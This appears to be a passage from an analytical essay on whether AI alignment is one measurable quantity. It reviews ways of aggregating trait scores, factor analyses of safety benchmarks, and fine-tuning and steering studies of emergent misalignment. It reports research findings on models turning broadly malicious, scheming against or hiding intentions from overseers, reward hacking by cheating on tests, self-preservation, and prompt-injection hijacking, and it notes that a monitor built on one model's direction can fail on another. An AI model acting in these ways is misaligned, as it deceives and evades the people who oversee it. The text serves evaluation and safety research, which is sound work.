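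D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most attractive responses are to give up the full ranking or to use more information than the order in which each trait ranks the systems. Averaging does the second. It needs the traits to have comparable units, so that a gain of 0.1 in honesty is worth some definite gain in judgment. Scoring every trait from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the developer replaces a random half of the honesty test with questions that every system answers honestly. The honesty scores become 0.95 for P, 0.90 for Q and 0.825 for R. R now has the highest average and also clears the 0.68 floor, although none of the systems has changed.

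Multiplying scores avoids the need for a common unit. Measuring honesty in percent instead of as a fraction, for example, makes every system's product 100 times as large without changing the ranking. But multiplication requires each trait to have a true zero, and some traits probably don't have one. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point out that the dimensions of one concept may need different kinds of scale. A developer might be able to count a system's lies from zero but only rank systems by how good their judgment is. Another impossibility theorem, by Anna Khmelnitskaya, seems to rule out any reasonable way of combining such scales. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem rests on too restrictive a view of measurement, though they don't offer a method for combining the scales.

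Even with comparable scales, there may be no single right set of weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden would then call "more aligned" vague. On their view, one system is definitely more aligned than another only if every acceptable way of combining the traits ranks it higher. Suppose everyone agrees only that honesty and acceptance of correction each deserve more weight than judgment. P has a higher weighted average than Q under any weights that fit this, so P is definitely more aligned than Q. How R compares with either remains open.

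Arrow's theorem is also less of a problem for judging whether a system is "aligned enough" than for judging whether one system is "more aligned" than another. A rule that sets a minimum for each trait can sort systems into those that pass and those that fail without ranking the systems within each group.

### Whether "aligned" works like "healthy"

Some everyday words seem to require a minimum on every trait they combine. Sassoon argues in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy* that a person usually has to be sound in every relevant respect to count as healthy, while one illness is enough to count as sick. Part of the evidence is that "healthy except for high blood pressure" sounds natural, and "sick except for normal blood pressure" does not. Sassoon had people rate such phrases for 18 pairs of opposites, and the positive words were generally more like "healthy" in this respect and the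 negative ones more like "sick".

In a second experiment, people read about two men who had each taken three medical tests. Dan's results were ideal on two tests but outside the normal range on the third. Sam's were barely within the normal range on all three, so Dan had the higher average. Among people who had to justify their answers, 94 percent called Sam healthy and 64 percent said Dan was not healthy. Only 18 percent thought Dan was healthier than Sam, so most of them were evidently not averaging the results.

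The floors were not absolute, however. When the tests were for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, and people didn't have to justify their answers, only 33 percent said Dan was not healthy. People were stricter about flu, chickenpox and pneumonia.

"Aligned" seems to pass the same test of language. "Aligned except that it lies to its operators" makes sense, while "misaligned except that it accepts correction" is odd. But how people use a word is weak evidence about which systems are safe to rely on, and the case for floors is stronger for some traits than for others. Dishonesty undermines the other scores, because a system that deceives its testers may have faked its acceptance of correction too. By contrast, P has poor judgment but is honest and usually accepts correction, so people who watch it closely could catch many of its mistakes. A high floor for honesty, with some room to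 trade off the other traits, seems more sensible than treating failure on any one trait as disqualifying.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt Sassoon's tentative suggestion that one person is healthier than another only if the first is at least as healthy in every respect, because too many people would then be impossible to compare. They instead rank people by overall health and call someone healthy if that person ranks at least as high as some standard. On that view, Dan could be healthy despite the failed test if his other results were good enough.

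### The "scalar fallacy"

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of training and judging models by a weighted sum of scores. They call it a "scalar fallacy" to assume that values can always compensate for one another in this way. One of their objections, also raised above about averages, is that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another.

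They also point out that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose three possible models have these scores for helpfulness and safety:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Neither X nor Z dominates Y, and a cautious developer might well prefer Y because it is the only model without a very low score. But if the weights add up to 1, Y's weighted sum is always 0.55, while the better of X and Z always gets at least 0.60. Training that maximizes the weighted sum would therefore never favor Y, whatever the weights. Using X half the time and Z the other half would average 0.60 on both values, but every answer would come from a model that is bad at one of them.

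This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against all scalars. The lowest score is also a single number, and ranking by it selects Y. For P, Q and R, the lowest scores are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.65, and a floor of 0.60 on every trait is the same as a threshold of 0.60 on the lowest score. If the floors differ, the threshold can apply to the smallest margin above a floor instead. Bao and colleagues draw the acceptable region with separate minimums for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which could be expressed this way. Regret is also a single number, and using it doesn't require assuming that traits can be traded at fixed rates.

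Any single number loses information. A lowest score of 0.50 doesn't show that P's problem is judgment, or what to do about it. Bao and colleagues want evaluators to keep the separate scores and look at how a model handles conflicts between values. They tried this with four models on 91 difficult prompts and judged that only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes. They built the prompts to be hard in this way, so the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

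A developer still has to decide whether to deploy the system, and that decision is yes or no however many scores there are. Bao and colleagues accept something close to this. They write that some deployment decisions "require convergence", because a shared safety policy can't preserve every disagreement forever. But having to make a yes-or-no decision doesn't make alignment a quantity. Recording "deploy" as 1 and "don't deploy" as 0 doesn't show how close a system came to the line. Only the rule behind the decision can show that, and the rule can be a set of minimum scores for each trait, a weighted sum or a vote.

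Rules can also be combined. Bao and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who urgently needs a board briefing about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. They think the model should first enforce privacy and the law, then find out what has happened and whether the officer is authorized, and only then help as much as it can. Privacy and the law are floors here, and the model makes trade-offs only once both are satisfied.

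### Different things called alignment

All these rules assume that people agree on what the scores are about. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. To call something aligned, they say, is to say that one thing agrees with another, so one has to ask what is being aligned and with what. They find three common answers:

| Meaning | What has to be aligned | With what |
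|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behavior that people can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in actual use in society | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The aims of very capable future systems | Aims that don't lead to an AI takeover |

A recommendation system that maximizes clicks may be perfectly aligned in the sense of task reliability, because its developer wanted that. But it is misaligned in the sense of social judiciousness if it makes people addicted or polarized. One person could call it well aligned and another badly aligned without disagreeing about any measurement, and no choice of weights would settle who is right.

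Work on one kind of alignment can also set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements could reduce the spread of misinformation, but Jha and colleagues note that a more competent model may be better at scheming against the people who oversee it. Training a model not to write down objectionable reasoning may please users while teaching it to hide its intentions.

Jha and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that no single ideal can unite the three because some interventions help one and harm another. They compare this to being red all over and green all over, but trade-offs alone don't show that people are using one word for different things. Running can strengthen someone's heart and wear out their knees, yet the condition of both is still part of health. The better argument, shown in the table, is that the three meanings aren't traits of the same thing. They apply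 to a model's answers today, its effects on society and the aims of some future system.

They also consider the milder objection that the three kinds of alignment mostly go together in practice. They grant that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, can help with more than one kind. But they see no published argument that the three go together in general, and they worry that evaluators will test the wrong thing. An auditor could check a system for demographic bias and pass it as aligned without testing whether it would copy itself to another computer, a risk that matters far more if the system's job is to help build its successor.

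## Do alignment traits rise and fall together across models?

The choice between averages, floors and priorities matters less if the traits rise and fall together in real models. Suppose models ranked in the same order on honesty, readiness to accept correction and judgment. Then every weighting would give that same ranking, and so would strict priority, voting and dominance. In 2026, three groups of researchers examined how close real language models come to this and got three different answers.

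### Correlations, components and factors

A correlation measures how closely two scores move together across a group of models. Researchers calculate it by expressing each score as a distance above or below the group's average, in units of the typical spread, then multiplying each model's two distances and averaging the products. The result is 1 if every model's two distances are equal, around 0 if the scores are unrelated, and −1 if the distances are always equal in size but opposite in direction. A rank correlation uses each model's position in the ranking instead of its score. For systems P, Q and R in the last section, the rank correlation between any two traits is −0.5, the lowest value that all three pairs of traits can share.

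With many traits, it helps to imagine each model as a point in a space with one axis per trait. If the traits go together, the points form a long, thin cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its trait scores. The share of all the variation that lies in this direction shows how much of the difference between models a single number can express. If there are k traits and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

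share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With three traits, this gives 33 percent if r is 0, 67 percent if r is 0.5 and 100 percent if r is 1.

Even random scores have a first principal component that explains more of the variation than any other, and testing only a few models exaggerates the effect. Researchers therefore compare the first component of the real scores with the one they get from random numbers, or from shuffling each trait's scores among the models.

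Factor analysis goes further and assumes that one or more hidden quantities, called factors, produce the scores. Each trait has a loading, which is how strongly its score moves with the factor. If honesty has a loading of 0.9 and acceptance of correction has a loading of 0.8, and only this factor links them, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Researchers can check such predictions against the measured correlations, so they can find that a one-factor explanation is wrong. Principal component analysis doesn't provide this test, because it produces a first component whatever the data.

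### Three studies of real models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that alignment behaves like one quantity. The study tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, from flattery to long-term sabotage. The scenarios put models under pressure. For example, one tests whether a model will take back its criticism of a business plan's flawed finances after the user claims to have worked at a startup accelerator. Claude Opus 4.5, itself one of the 24 models, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

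About 95 percent of the correlations between behaviors were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2 percent of the variation, and the second explained 7.8 percent. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14 percent. Petrova and Burden compare their result to the general factor in intelligence research, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

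Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, at −0.113. On Petrova and Burden's scale a 5 marks the best conduct, so a negative loading should mean that models with better general scores did slightly worse on self-preservation, though Petrova and Burden take it to mean that these models are less self-preserving. Either way, the loading is close to zero, and the component accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in self-preservation. It is therefore almost no help in predicting a trait that matters a great deal in a system people may need to switch off.

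OpenAI found much weaker links between traits among its own models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* compares 13 of them, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy and other behavior. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107. Shuffling the scores 10,000 times gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95 percent of cases, so the link is weak but probably real. The first component explained 28.2 percent of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent expected by chance.

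The researchers also left out one evaluation at a time and used the others to predict how the models would rank on it. The average rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, better than chance but too weak to replace the missing test. Two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) did not, even though they had the same purpose. The researchers started from the view that alignment is "not obviously a single measurable quantity" and might be one property, a few related ones or a loose collection of separate behaviors. They took the correlations as a sign that the evaluations are not independent and may share underlying factors.

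Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, had many more models and far fewer tests. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used the 134 models with complete scores for their factor analysis. Instead of counting safe answers, they estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with a formula from educational testing:

probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

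Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This keeps a benchmark's many very easy or very hard questions from distorting the comparison.

One factor explained 47 percent of the variation in these abilities, but it predicted the correlations between them badly. Its error on a standard measure was 0.32, when a close fit would be below 0.06. Two factors explained 69 percent of the variation and three explained 77 percent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Whether there were two factors or three depended on the statistical criterion used, and even three did not bring the error below 0.06,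 so the evidence that one factor is not enough is much stronger than the evidence for any exact number.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement is probably due to studies measuring different behaviors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examines only whether models refuse harmful requests, and finds a single dimension more than seven times as strong as the next. This is good evidence that models refuse different kinds of harmful request in much the same way, but not that a model that refuses them will also admit its mistakes.

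Some benchmarks reward opposite behavior. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give credit for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses nearly everything does well on the first two and badly on the third. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, the two refusal benchmarks had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. The three correlations average −0.18, or 0.78 if the OR-Bench-Hard score is reversed. Petrova and Burden give their top score only to responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so a model couldn't do well across their scenarios just by refusing.

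An average correlation can therefore be low for different reasons. Across all eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.10, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.107, even though some of the eight were closely related. The formula above suggests that a plain average of OpenAI's 33 scores would account for only about 13 percent of the variation, less than half of what the first component did, so the component must weight the evaluations very unequally. In Petrova and Burden's data, a plain average would account for about 55 percent, close to the component's 60.

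The range of models matters too, because a narrow range usually weakens correlations. For example, the link between height and weight would be harder to see among jockeys than among people in general. OpenAI's models came from one company and probably had similar training, while Petrova and Burden's had average scores ranging from 2.92 to 4.66.

Petrova and Burden used only one AI judge, which could have made their factor look stronger than it is. People who grade several traits of the same work tend to let their overall impression affect every grade, which is called the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures this effect in AI judges of essays. After allowing for real differences between essays, the judges' scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26. On matched essays, though, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the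 two human raters. The risk is smaller in Petrova and Burden's study because each scenario was about one behavior. But a judge biased toward a model's general style could still have scored that model too generously in every scenario.

The judge's scores on 50 scenarios correlated well with the average human score (0.84). The judge and the human raters agreed fairly well on which good behaviors were present, but hardly at all on which bad ones were. The judge may therefore be reliable about how good a conversation is overall without being reliable about what was wrong with it, and a study of separate traits needs both.

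Small samples make these results less certain. Petrova and Burden had fewer models (24) than behaviors (37), and OpenAI had fewer models (13) than evaluations (33). Models from the same developer are also not fully independent. The size of Petrova and Burden's first component is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual loadings could change with other models. There could also be a weaker second factor that these data can't distinguish from chance.

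*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Two safety scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

They also found no common factor that stood out from chance in tests of AI agents, though five scores for 18 models are too few to rule one out. Llama-3.1-8B completed the least of the harmful tasks it was given, which made it the safest of the 18 by that measure. But it recognized only 4 percent of harmless transcripts as harmless, and hidden instructions hijacked it about two-thirds of the time. The harmful-task score is the same whether a model refuses a task or fails at it, so this small model may have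 looked safe partly because it was bad at the tasks.

### Capability as the common cause

Competence, like incompetence, can make a model look safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quantified this worry in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They computed the first principal component of models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. For chat models, this component explained about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

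| Benchmark | What a high score rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with one another, so the first three benchmarks correlated with capability as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlate with each other. Those three mostly reward knowledge or skill, while the last two test how a model tends to behave. A common factor in a set of tests like the first three could be little more than intelligence. But Ren and colleagues warn against guessing a test's correlation with capability from its description,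 and recommend measuring it every time.

An honesty test that counts true statements can't distinguish a lying model from a mistaken one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first gave a model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write something misleading for an employer, then asked it neutral questions to find out what it believed. They counted a statement as a lie only if it contradicted the model's own belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

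Later results are also mixed. In 2026, Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability tests. Across the 19 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so capability would account for about 52 percent of the variation in the factor. The part of the factor unrelated to capability would still account for roughly 29 percent of all the variation in the study's alignment scores. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models).

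OpenAI's researchers removed the part of each alignment score that they could predict from tests of science, mathematics and programming. The average correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above the chance range, and the first component explained 28.8 percent of the remaining variance. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* therefore gives some evidence of a common influence besides capability, at least in one company's models.

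Whether to remove capability from an alignment score depends on what the score is for. Christiano's sense of alignment leaves out skill, so a score that rises only because a system knows more is a bad measure of it. Someone deciding whether to let a system train its successor cares about both intentions and skill, but a single factor that mixes them is a poor guide, because skill makes a system with bad intentions more dangerous.

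### From a common factor to a single quantity

Even a factor unrelated to capability might not be a property of the models. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and sound systems than cheap ones, so a principal component analysis of cars would find a strong general factor, which we could call quality. But brakes don't depend on sound systems. They are better in the same cars because the manufacturers of expensive cars spend more on everything, and a mechanic could still remove the brakes from the highest-quality car without affecting its seats or sound system.

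Alignment training may work in the same way. A developer with a large safety team can train a model to be honest, resist manipulation and accept correction, while a developer without one may do little to train any of these traits. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could be "an artifact of developers applying similar training interventions". The closed models in their study averaged 4.05 and the open ones 3.41, a gap they attribute partly to greater spending on alignment. Comparing finished models can't show whether changing one trait would change the others. Testing that requires a training experiment, and OpenAI has run some.

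If honesty and acceptance of correction go together only because the same companies work on both, the correlation may not hold when an AI designs its successor. That AI may not train its successor the way today's developers train their models. If it improved the successor's honesty and neglected the rest, it could produce a combination of traits that no current model has, and an honesty score would no longer predict acceptance of correction.

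Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluators might test a few well-chosen behaviors as proxies for the rest. That could work for estimating a model's average behavior, but it would be a risky way to find its worst trait. Suppose a model is one standard deviation better than average on the general factor, roughly the top sixth, and the factor explains 60 percent of the variation in every trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model has about an 11 percent chance of being below average on any given trait, which works out to about four traits out of 37.

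Their own results include milder examples of this. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top model, averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness, which covers attempts to trick a model into abandoning its usual conduct. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. If a successor's training depended on resisting manipulation, the overall score of 4.66 would be the wrong one to use, which is a good reason to set a separate minimum for such a trait.

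Correlations depend on differences between models, so they cannot reveal a weakness that all models share equally. Petrova and Burden had to exclude 27 scenarios from their factor analysis because every model got the same score, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also dropped questions of this kind. Such questions don't help rank models, but one that every model gets wrong may be the most important question on the test.

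### Why a common factor would not reveal a threshold

Suppose none of these problems arose, and every pair of traits had a correlation of exactly 1. The first two assumptions behind "aligned enough" would then hold for the models in the study. Any two models could be ranked, and one number would express the ranking. The dispute between floors and averages would also mostly disappear, because each trait's minimum would correspond to some value of the common factor, and a system that met the most demanding minimum would meet all the others.

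Someone would still have to choose the minimums, though, and the correlations couldn't help. Calculating a correlation starts by subtracting the group's average, which removes the information about how good the models are overall. If every model in Petrova and Burden's study had been one point worse on every behavior, the correlations, loadings and shares of variation would be exactly the same. The factor analysis therefore can't show how many of the 24 models, if any, are good enough to help build a successor.

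Looking for a gap in the scores would not show whether alignment has a threshold either. Petrova and Burden found no clear gap. Their models' scores spread out continuously, with those ranked 6th to 18th only 0.55 points apart. Outcomes could still change suddenly somewhere along that scale, just as water warms smoothly until it boils. If the models had instead formed a good group and a bad group with nothing between them, this might only mean that nobody had built a mediocre one.

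The three factor studies measured how models score on tests, not what happens to their successors. Even strong agreement among those scores wouldn't show whether alignment has a threshold or where it lies. To find out, researchers could let systems with different scores help train successors, under close supervision, and record whether the successors' errors shrink or grow. A threshold would show up as a narrow range of scores in which errors go from growing to shrinking.

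## Does changing one trait change the others?

Alignment traits may be correlated across finished models only because the same developers train for all of them. To test this, researchers can train one model a little further to change one kind of behavior, then measure the others. The developer, its budget and nearly all of the model's earlier training stay the same, so they can't explain any changes in the other traits. If the traits share a cause inside the model, changing one should change the others, and if they don't, the others should stay roughly the same.

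The test can still mislead, because extra training sometimes damages a model in general ways and the new examples may teach more than the researchers intended. A good experiment therefore compares the model with others that had similar extra training without the behavior in question.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The answers were only code, with no comment warning the user about the flaws. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful or illegal advice and declared that AI should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code.

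On a selected set of such questions, its answers were misaligned 20 percent of the time, versus 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers picked the questions, these rates don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They called the spread from a narrow task to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

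Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the extra training alone did not cause the misalignment. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not become broadly misaligned when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, say for a class on security. The code is identical in both cases, but the assistant harms an unsuspecting user only when the user hasn't asked for insecure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers.

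In another control, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strictness in refusing was almost unrelated to truthfulness across models. These training experiments show that refusal and general malice can also change separately within one model.

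Some of the best evidence for a single axis comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or the insecure code, then tried to undo the damage with correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models chose harmful options when asked about their intentions, and how harmful the models rated themselves. Across the 15 resulting models, the rank correlations between the three measures were between 0.79 and 0.90. These are the average scores, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful:

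| Stage | Answers | Stated intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Every measure moves in the same direction at each step, but by different amounts. Correct trivia answers cut the models' stated harmful intentions by about 90 percent but the harmfulness of their answers by only about 40 percent. Someone relying on the stated intentions would have thought the models had nearly recovered. The gap was mostly in the smaller models, since the harmfulness of answers fell to 0.18 in the largest. The high correlations are also partly due to the wide range of models, from normal to deliberately damaged.

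### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice tends to become misaligned in general, not only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that this happens because the general solution is more efficient (a change of a given size to the model fits the bad examples better) and more stable (small random disturbances worsen the fit less). Roughly, "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". A model can still learn the narrow habit if its training also penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects.

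In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, which controls how strongly each step of training changes the model. They were looking for a schedule that would teach the model the narrow task just as well but leave it better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example.

Removing parts of the model worked better. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers identified a small set of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) linked to emergent misalignment in one subject. Deleting them reduced emergent misalignment when the model was then fine-tuned on a different subject, which suggests that emergent misalignment depends on some of the same weights in both subjects. The model still learned the narrow bad behavior, so that behavior must depend at least partly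 on other weights. Deleting random weights had no such effect. Neither did deleting the weights behind harmful responses, so complying with a harmful request again looks separate from emergent misalignment.

Traits therefore seem to move together by default, under ordinary training, and people can separate them with extra effort.

### Directions inside a model

Researchers have also looked for the shared cause. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Suppose the list had only three numbers, which averaged (2, 5, 1) when the model gave misaligned answers and (1, 5, 3) when it gave acceptable ones. The difference, (1, 0, −2), would be a candidate for a "misalignment direction".

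Researchers test a candidate direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs. If adding the direction makes a normal model misbehave and subtracting it makes a misaligned model behave, the direction helps cause the misbehavior and isn't merely a sign of it.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

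Wang and colleagues called the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. The change in its activity distinguished every misaligned model in this comparison from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. If further training makes bad advice more likely by making a villain more prominent, it also makes the villain's other bad behavior more likely.

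Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found comparable features in four models with publicly available weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering a single feature could make aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers, or return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

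### One axis or several

The toxic persona feature can switch general misconduct on and off, but it doesn't seem to be a single scale of alignment. It was one of OpenAI's ten features, and the others, several of which related to sarcasm, had different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

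Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives separate directions for malice, sycophancy and hallucination. To find the direction for malice, the researchers instructed a model to be evil, then to be kind, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. This method produces one vector for each trait researchers ask about, even if the vectors overlap heavily, so having three vectors doesn't by itself show that the three traits are independent. OpenAI's researchers checked for overlap among their own features and found that the top ones were much more alike than random features but not equivalent, as one would expect if misaligned behaviors partly overlapped.

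Researchers disagree more about whether separately trained models share one direction. They compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

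Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that those datasets were too similar because they all consisted of people asking for advice. In the model Olmo 3.1, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Format accounted for part of the difference. When they rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the resulting direction in another model had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

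They then tried to repair an Olmo model that bad medical advice had misaligned, by removing a direction from its activations. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 percent to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3 percent. If both directions measured the same quantity, the second repair should have helped. The insecure-code direction may have been a poor measurement, for example because it captured something about writing code as well as misconduct. Even so, a monitor built on one model's direction could fail badly on another model.

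Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning activates an evil character that then appears everywhere. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations on each test question and its activations on the training examples. The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. An overall misalignment score therefore depends partly on which questions the testers chose.

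These results fit a common component better than complete independence, since one cause can worsen many behaviors. But they count against the stronger claim that this component is all there is to alignment. If alignment were a single axis, researchers could not increase illegal advice without increasing factual errors, or train a model to comply with harmful requests without making it malicious.

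### OpenAI's training in beneficial traits

Good behavior can spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes experiments in which OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. OpenAI replaced 5 percent of the standard data with conversations that rewarded fifteen beneficial traits. The conversations covered twelve areas, including law, engineering and creative writing. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

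The researchers then compared the two on 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI already used for other purposes. They also tried two variations on the training.

| What the added 5 percent rewarded | Evaluations | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits in twelve areas | 53 outside the training data | 44 better, 30 of them significantly; 3 significantly worse |
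| Beneficial behavior in health conversations only | 19 outside health | 17 better, 14 of them significantly; 1 significantly worse |
| Generic helpfulness, in the same conversations as the first run | 10 representative ones | None significantly better |

The first model's scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points over all 53 evaluations, including those that got worse. In the health-only run, the average gain was 11.3 points. On a test with coding tasks that models can complete only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though the added conversations were all about health. In the generic helpfulness run, rewarding the model for following instructions and being helpful had no measurable effect. The conversations were therefore not enough without rewards for handling them honestly, cautiously and so on.

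This is strong evidence that training can improve many kinds of conduct together, but it is a weaker test of whether changing one trait changes another. The main run rewarded all fifteen traits at once, and the health run narrowed only the subject matter. To find out whether training a model to be honest also makes it more accepting of correction, researchers would have to reward honesty alone and measure the other traits.

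The traits also stayed unequal. All seven that OpenAI tested directly improved, but acceptance of correction rose only from 0.264 to 0.468, while fairness rose from 0.532 to 0.764. The improved model would still fail a requirement of at least 0.5 on every trait. The paper doesn't name the three significant regressions, and a developer who planned to let the model train a successor would need to know whether they concerned something minor or something like sabotage.

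Some of the gains came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. OpenAI checked 20 evaluations using only the cases where neither model refused, and the trained model still did better on 19, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured the traits OpenAI had trained the model on. For the other 13, the average gain works out to about 0.06, and on a test of scheming the scores were nearly the same (0.549 and 0.551).

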